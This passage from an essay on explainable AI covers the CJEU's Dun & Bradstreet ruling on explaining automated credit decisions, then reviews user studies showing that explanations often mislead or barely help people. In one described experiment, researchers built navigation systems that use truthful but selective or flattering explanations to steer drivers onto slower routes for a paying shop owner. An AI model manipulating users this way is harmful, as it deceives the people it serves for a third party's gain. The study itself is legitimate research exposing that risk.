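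Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment was the opposite. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges that produce each value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

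In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU compared the language versions of the GDPR and found that "meaningful" can suggest useful, important or easy to understand, and that these senses complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that mean "procedure" and "principles". The court then turned to the purpose of the right and noted that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

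The court concluded that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

So the court requires both a true account and one that the person can follow. Applied to the bank, the two conditions work separately:

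| What the bank offers | True of the actual procedure? | Can the applicant follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every multiplication the network performed | Yes | No |
| "We gave all your data equal weight", although the network did not | No | Yes |
| "We would have approved you with 5,000 more income", after running the network on that case | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes |
| The same sentence, taken from LIME's line without a check | Perhaps not | Yes |

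It is less clear how much of the system's internal working an account has to describe. The court refers to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", but doesn't use "mechanism" in the philosophers' sense. It also suggests that the court in Vienna could accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result. The same statements could all be true of two networks that work by different steps, as with the two sorting programs. If such a statement is enough, "actually applied" means that the account must be right about how the decision depended on the person's data, but doesn't have to describe the internal steps.

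A statement about other possible data might not be enough in CK's case. If the court in Vienna confirms that the real assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet gave her, the firm has to explain the difference. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary with no legal force, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and *how* it used them. The corresponding paragraph in the English text of the judgment mentions only which data were used.

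The law treats CK as a receiver, but the explanation she receives must enable her to contest the decision. A court has the final say on whether it is good enough, and CK may not see all the evidence for it. If the firm believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much to pass on to her. Austria can't make a rule that trade secrets normally take priority, so Zednik's point about who owns the processes carries some weight but doesn't decide the case. If the formula stays secret, CK can't compare it with the explanation and has to rely on someone who has seen both. Zednik similarly expected people to rely on expert witnesses when they can't learn the relevant facts themselves.

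## What do studies with users show?

Researchers who propose a way of explaining AI seldom check whether it helps anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting an evaluation with people, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment". The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, reported a study with people.

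The true share is probably higher. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list that included "test", "trial" and "interview". "Study" isn't on the list, so the search would miss a paper that mentions only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, read papers instead of searching for phrases and found a higher share. About one in five of the 300 papers they surveyed from leading AI conferences had an evaluation with users.

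The total also includes papers that never claim to help lay people. Some of these use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which experts can check directly. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need a user study. They suppose that these papers are a small minority, but did not count them. They add that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their claims on people.

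Some of the 128 studies are also weak. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### Liking, predicting and deciding

Asking people whether something is explainable measures whether they like it or feel that they understand it. Other studies test whether people can predict what the model will do, or whether they make better decisions with its help. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a clerk at the bank who learns that the network refuses almost everyone from one postcode can predict many refusals, but still doesn't know which of those applicants would repay a loan. Another clerk might make good decisions by copying an accurate network without knowing how it works.

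Simulatability is researchers' term for the second outcome, predicting a model's output with the help of its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

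### Reading too much into an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were correct. Each participant saw four kinds:

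- the full model, either a decision tree or a formula with its weights;
- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall;
- a picture of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the measurements;
- a counterfactual, which gave a small change that would reverse the prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on insulin, but not whether more insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

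Participants were right about the information in the picture 85 per cent of the time, in the bar chart 68 per cent, in the counterfactual 53 per cent and in the full model 50 per cent. They did much worse on statements that the explanations didn't settle. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't tell. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times. With the bar chart and the full model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who saw that they couldn't draw one.

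Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misinterpret an explanation if it is easy to understand. Their evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the counterfactual hard to understand and over-interpreted it least, which supports the conclusion. But they understood the full model worst, and over-interpreted it about as often as the two clearest explanations. The statements also differed between explanations and may not have been equally difficult. It is safer to conclude that people can misread an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model, and that understanding its contents doesn't reliably help them notice its limits.

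### Can people predict the model?

If a faithful explanation can still mislead, how much does faithfulness matter to users? *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling how faithful the explanations were. In the study, 200 people looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule. One short section of each line decided the class, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation's highlighting to know where to look.

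The highlighting was centred on the right section for some participants, but for others the researchers moved it sideways so that it only partly overlapped that section. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

| Overlap with the right section | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
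| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so faithfulness did help. It is unclear whether a small loss of faithfulness matters, because the difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be due to chance. Below 70 per cent, further losses could make little difference.

Even with fully correct highlighting, only 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers. Twelve of those 23 could name the pattern, nine described a different one and two reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without working out the pattern, or they may have been unable to put it into words. People's impressions of their own understanding were unreliable. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although nobody in that group got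 more than 75 per cent right.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which might be easier to use than highlighting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a plausible detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

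Because studies with people are hard to run on a large scale, some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants. When Hong and Roth tried this, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with two points for the volunteers. On questions that people had also answered, the stand-in made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. As the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns, simulated users can also bypass the explanation, so their success may have little to do with it.

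Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about such texts. For each question, participants chose which of four marked sentences the model had needed to write a later sentence. The researchers had found the correct answer by deleting sentences and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

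In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave this length made no difference, but deleting a remark about breaking the problem down step by step did. This example also shows a limit of the test, because the original question gave the length too. The model had two sources for it, so deleting one would have no effect even if the model normally used both. The study is good evidence that people can't predict what such deletions will do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

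### Do people decide better?

Doctors and loan officers usually want to make a good decision rather than predict a model's output. A study that compares people given an AI prediction and an explanation with people given no help can't show what the explanation contributed, because the prediction alone may account for any difference. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by combining the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. All the experiments involved classification, such as deciding whether a review is genuine.

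| Comparison | Participants | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one point. Even that may be too high, because in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, the gain from explanations was 0.05, which Haag couldn't distinguish from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies with saliency maps, likewise found that results depended strongly on how accurate the AI was and surprisingly little on the explanations.

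The most encouraging evidence comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 80 per cent and the two together 78 per cent, the AI has helped the doctor, but the pair still fails this demanding test. On average, the pairs in these studies did worse than the better partner alone.

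Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human-AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better. One possible reason is that explanations direct people's attention to what the AI relies on, and feedback teaches them when relying on it works.

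This idea is promising, but the evidence is limited. None of the studies compared groups with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The range of plausible values for the gain of 0.30 also includes zero. Feedback is also hard to arrange in some jobs. A bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

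Explanations can also change how often people follow an AI without improving their judgment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy didn't improve. For example, suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If an explanation persuades someone to follow it in four more of the 80 cases it gets right and four more of the 20 it gets wrong, their accuracy stays the same. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring whether people recover from an AI's errors, not only how confident or trusting they feel.

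### Good practice in the service of bad advice

Someone who knows what people like in an explanation can use that knowledge against them. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, imagine a shop owner who pays to have a navigation system send drivers past the shop. They built several such systems, using Miller's findings about how people explain things to one another. Fifty participants chose a route on maps that showed the travel time for each route. They then received a recommendation, usually for a slower route, and chose again.

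One system gave a long, truthful description of traffic lights and topography that added nothing useful. Another compared its route only with slower ones. A third recited general formulas for travel time, and a fourth flattered the driver's taste. The first two changed people's choices more than 43 per cent of the time, the third 15 per cent and the fourth 18 per cent. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. When the researchers asked which system they would install in their own car, 40 per cent chose the first and 38 per cent the second.

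For comparison, the researchers built a system that made equally bad recommendations without explaining them, and showed a plain table of routes ranked by speed. This system changed people's choices 10.7 per cent of the time. The explanations probably account for much of the difference, but the table would also have made the faster routes easier to spot. Participants lost nothing by choosing a slower imaginary route, so they may have been more willing to follow advice than real drivers would be.

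The system supplied the alternatives in the selective comparisons, whereas in Miller's account the person asking the question does. A driver who could ask "Why not the blue route?" would be harder to mislead, and Masters and colleagues recommend helping people make comparisons for themselves. Sullivan's requirement that users know what an explanation leaves out would also count against this system.

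### What user studies can and can't establish

The outcomes diverge in practice as well as in principle, although no study in this table measured all of them.

| Explanation | Do people like it or feel surer? | Can they predict the model? | Do they decide better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective comparisons of routes (Masters and colleagues) | Yes, 38% would install the system | Not tested | No, many switched to a worse route |
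| GPT-4's explanations of its answers (Hong and Roth) | Yes, much surer | Hardly any better | Not tested |
| Fully correct highlighting (Baer and colleagues) | 59% felt that they understood | Fewer than half did so well | Not tested |

For a realist, success with users is not evidence that anyone has found a mechanism. People can predict a model while describing the wrong rule, as nine of Baer and colleagues' best predictors did, and they can make better decisions just because the AI is accurate. People can also misunderstand explanations that are faithful by design, as most of Xuan and colleagues' participants did when they drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support. A realist who also wants explanations to make networks safer has to show separately that the people in charge understand the explanations.

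The constructive reading depends more on user studies, because it judges an explanation by how well it serves a purpose. Its defenders therefore have to say which outcome and whose purpose matter. The selective comparisons, for example, served the shop owner very well. If the driver's purpose is the one that matters, someone has to check the recommended route against the real travel times, not just ask whether the driver is satisfied.

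On the combined reading, an explanation of a network for a particular group of people must be tested both against the network and with those people. Baer and colleagues come closest to doing both, since they set the accuracy of the highlighting and measured what people learned from it. But their simulated AI was never wrong, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct guide to the task. They propose varying the two separately to find out whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a bad rule. Their measure of accuracy also concerned which part of the input mattered, not the steps inside a network, so their experiment doesn't show whether people understand a network better when an explanation matches its internal steps.
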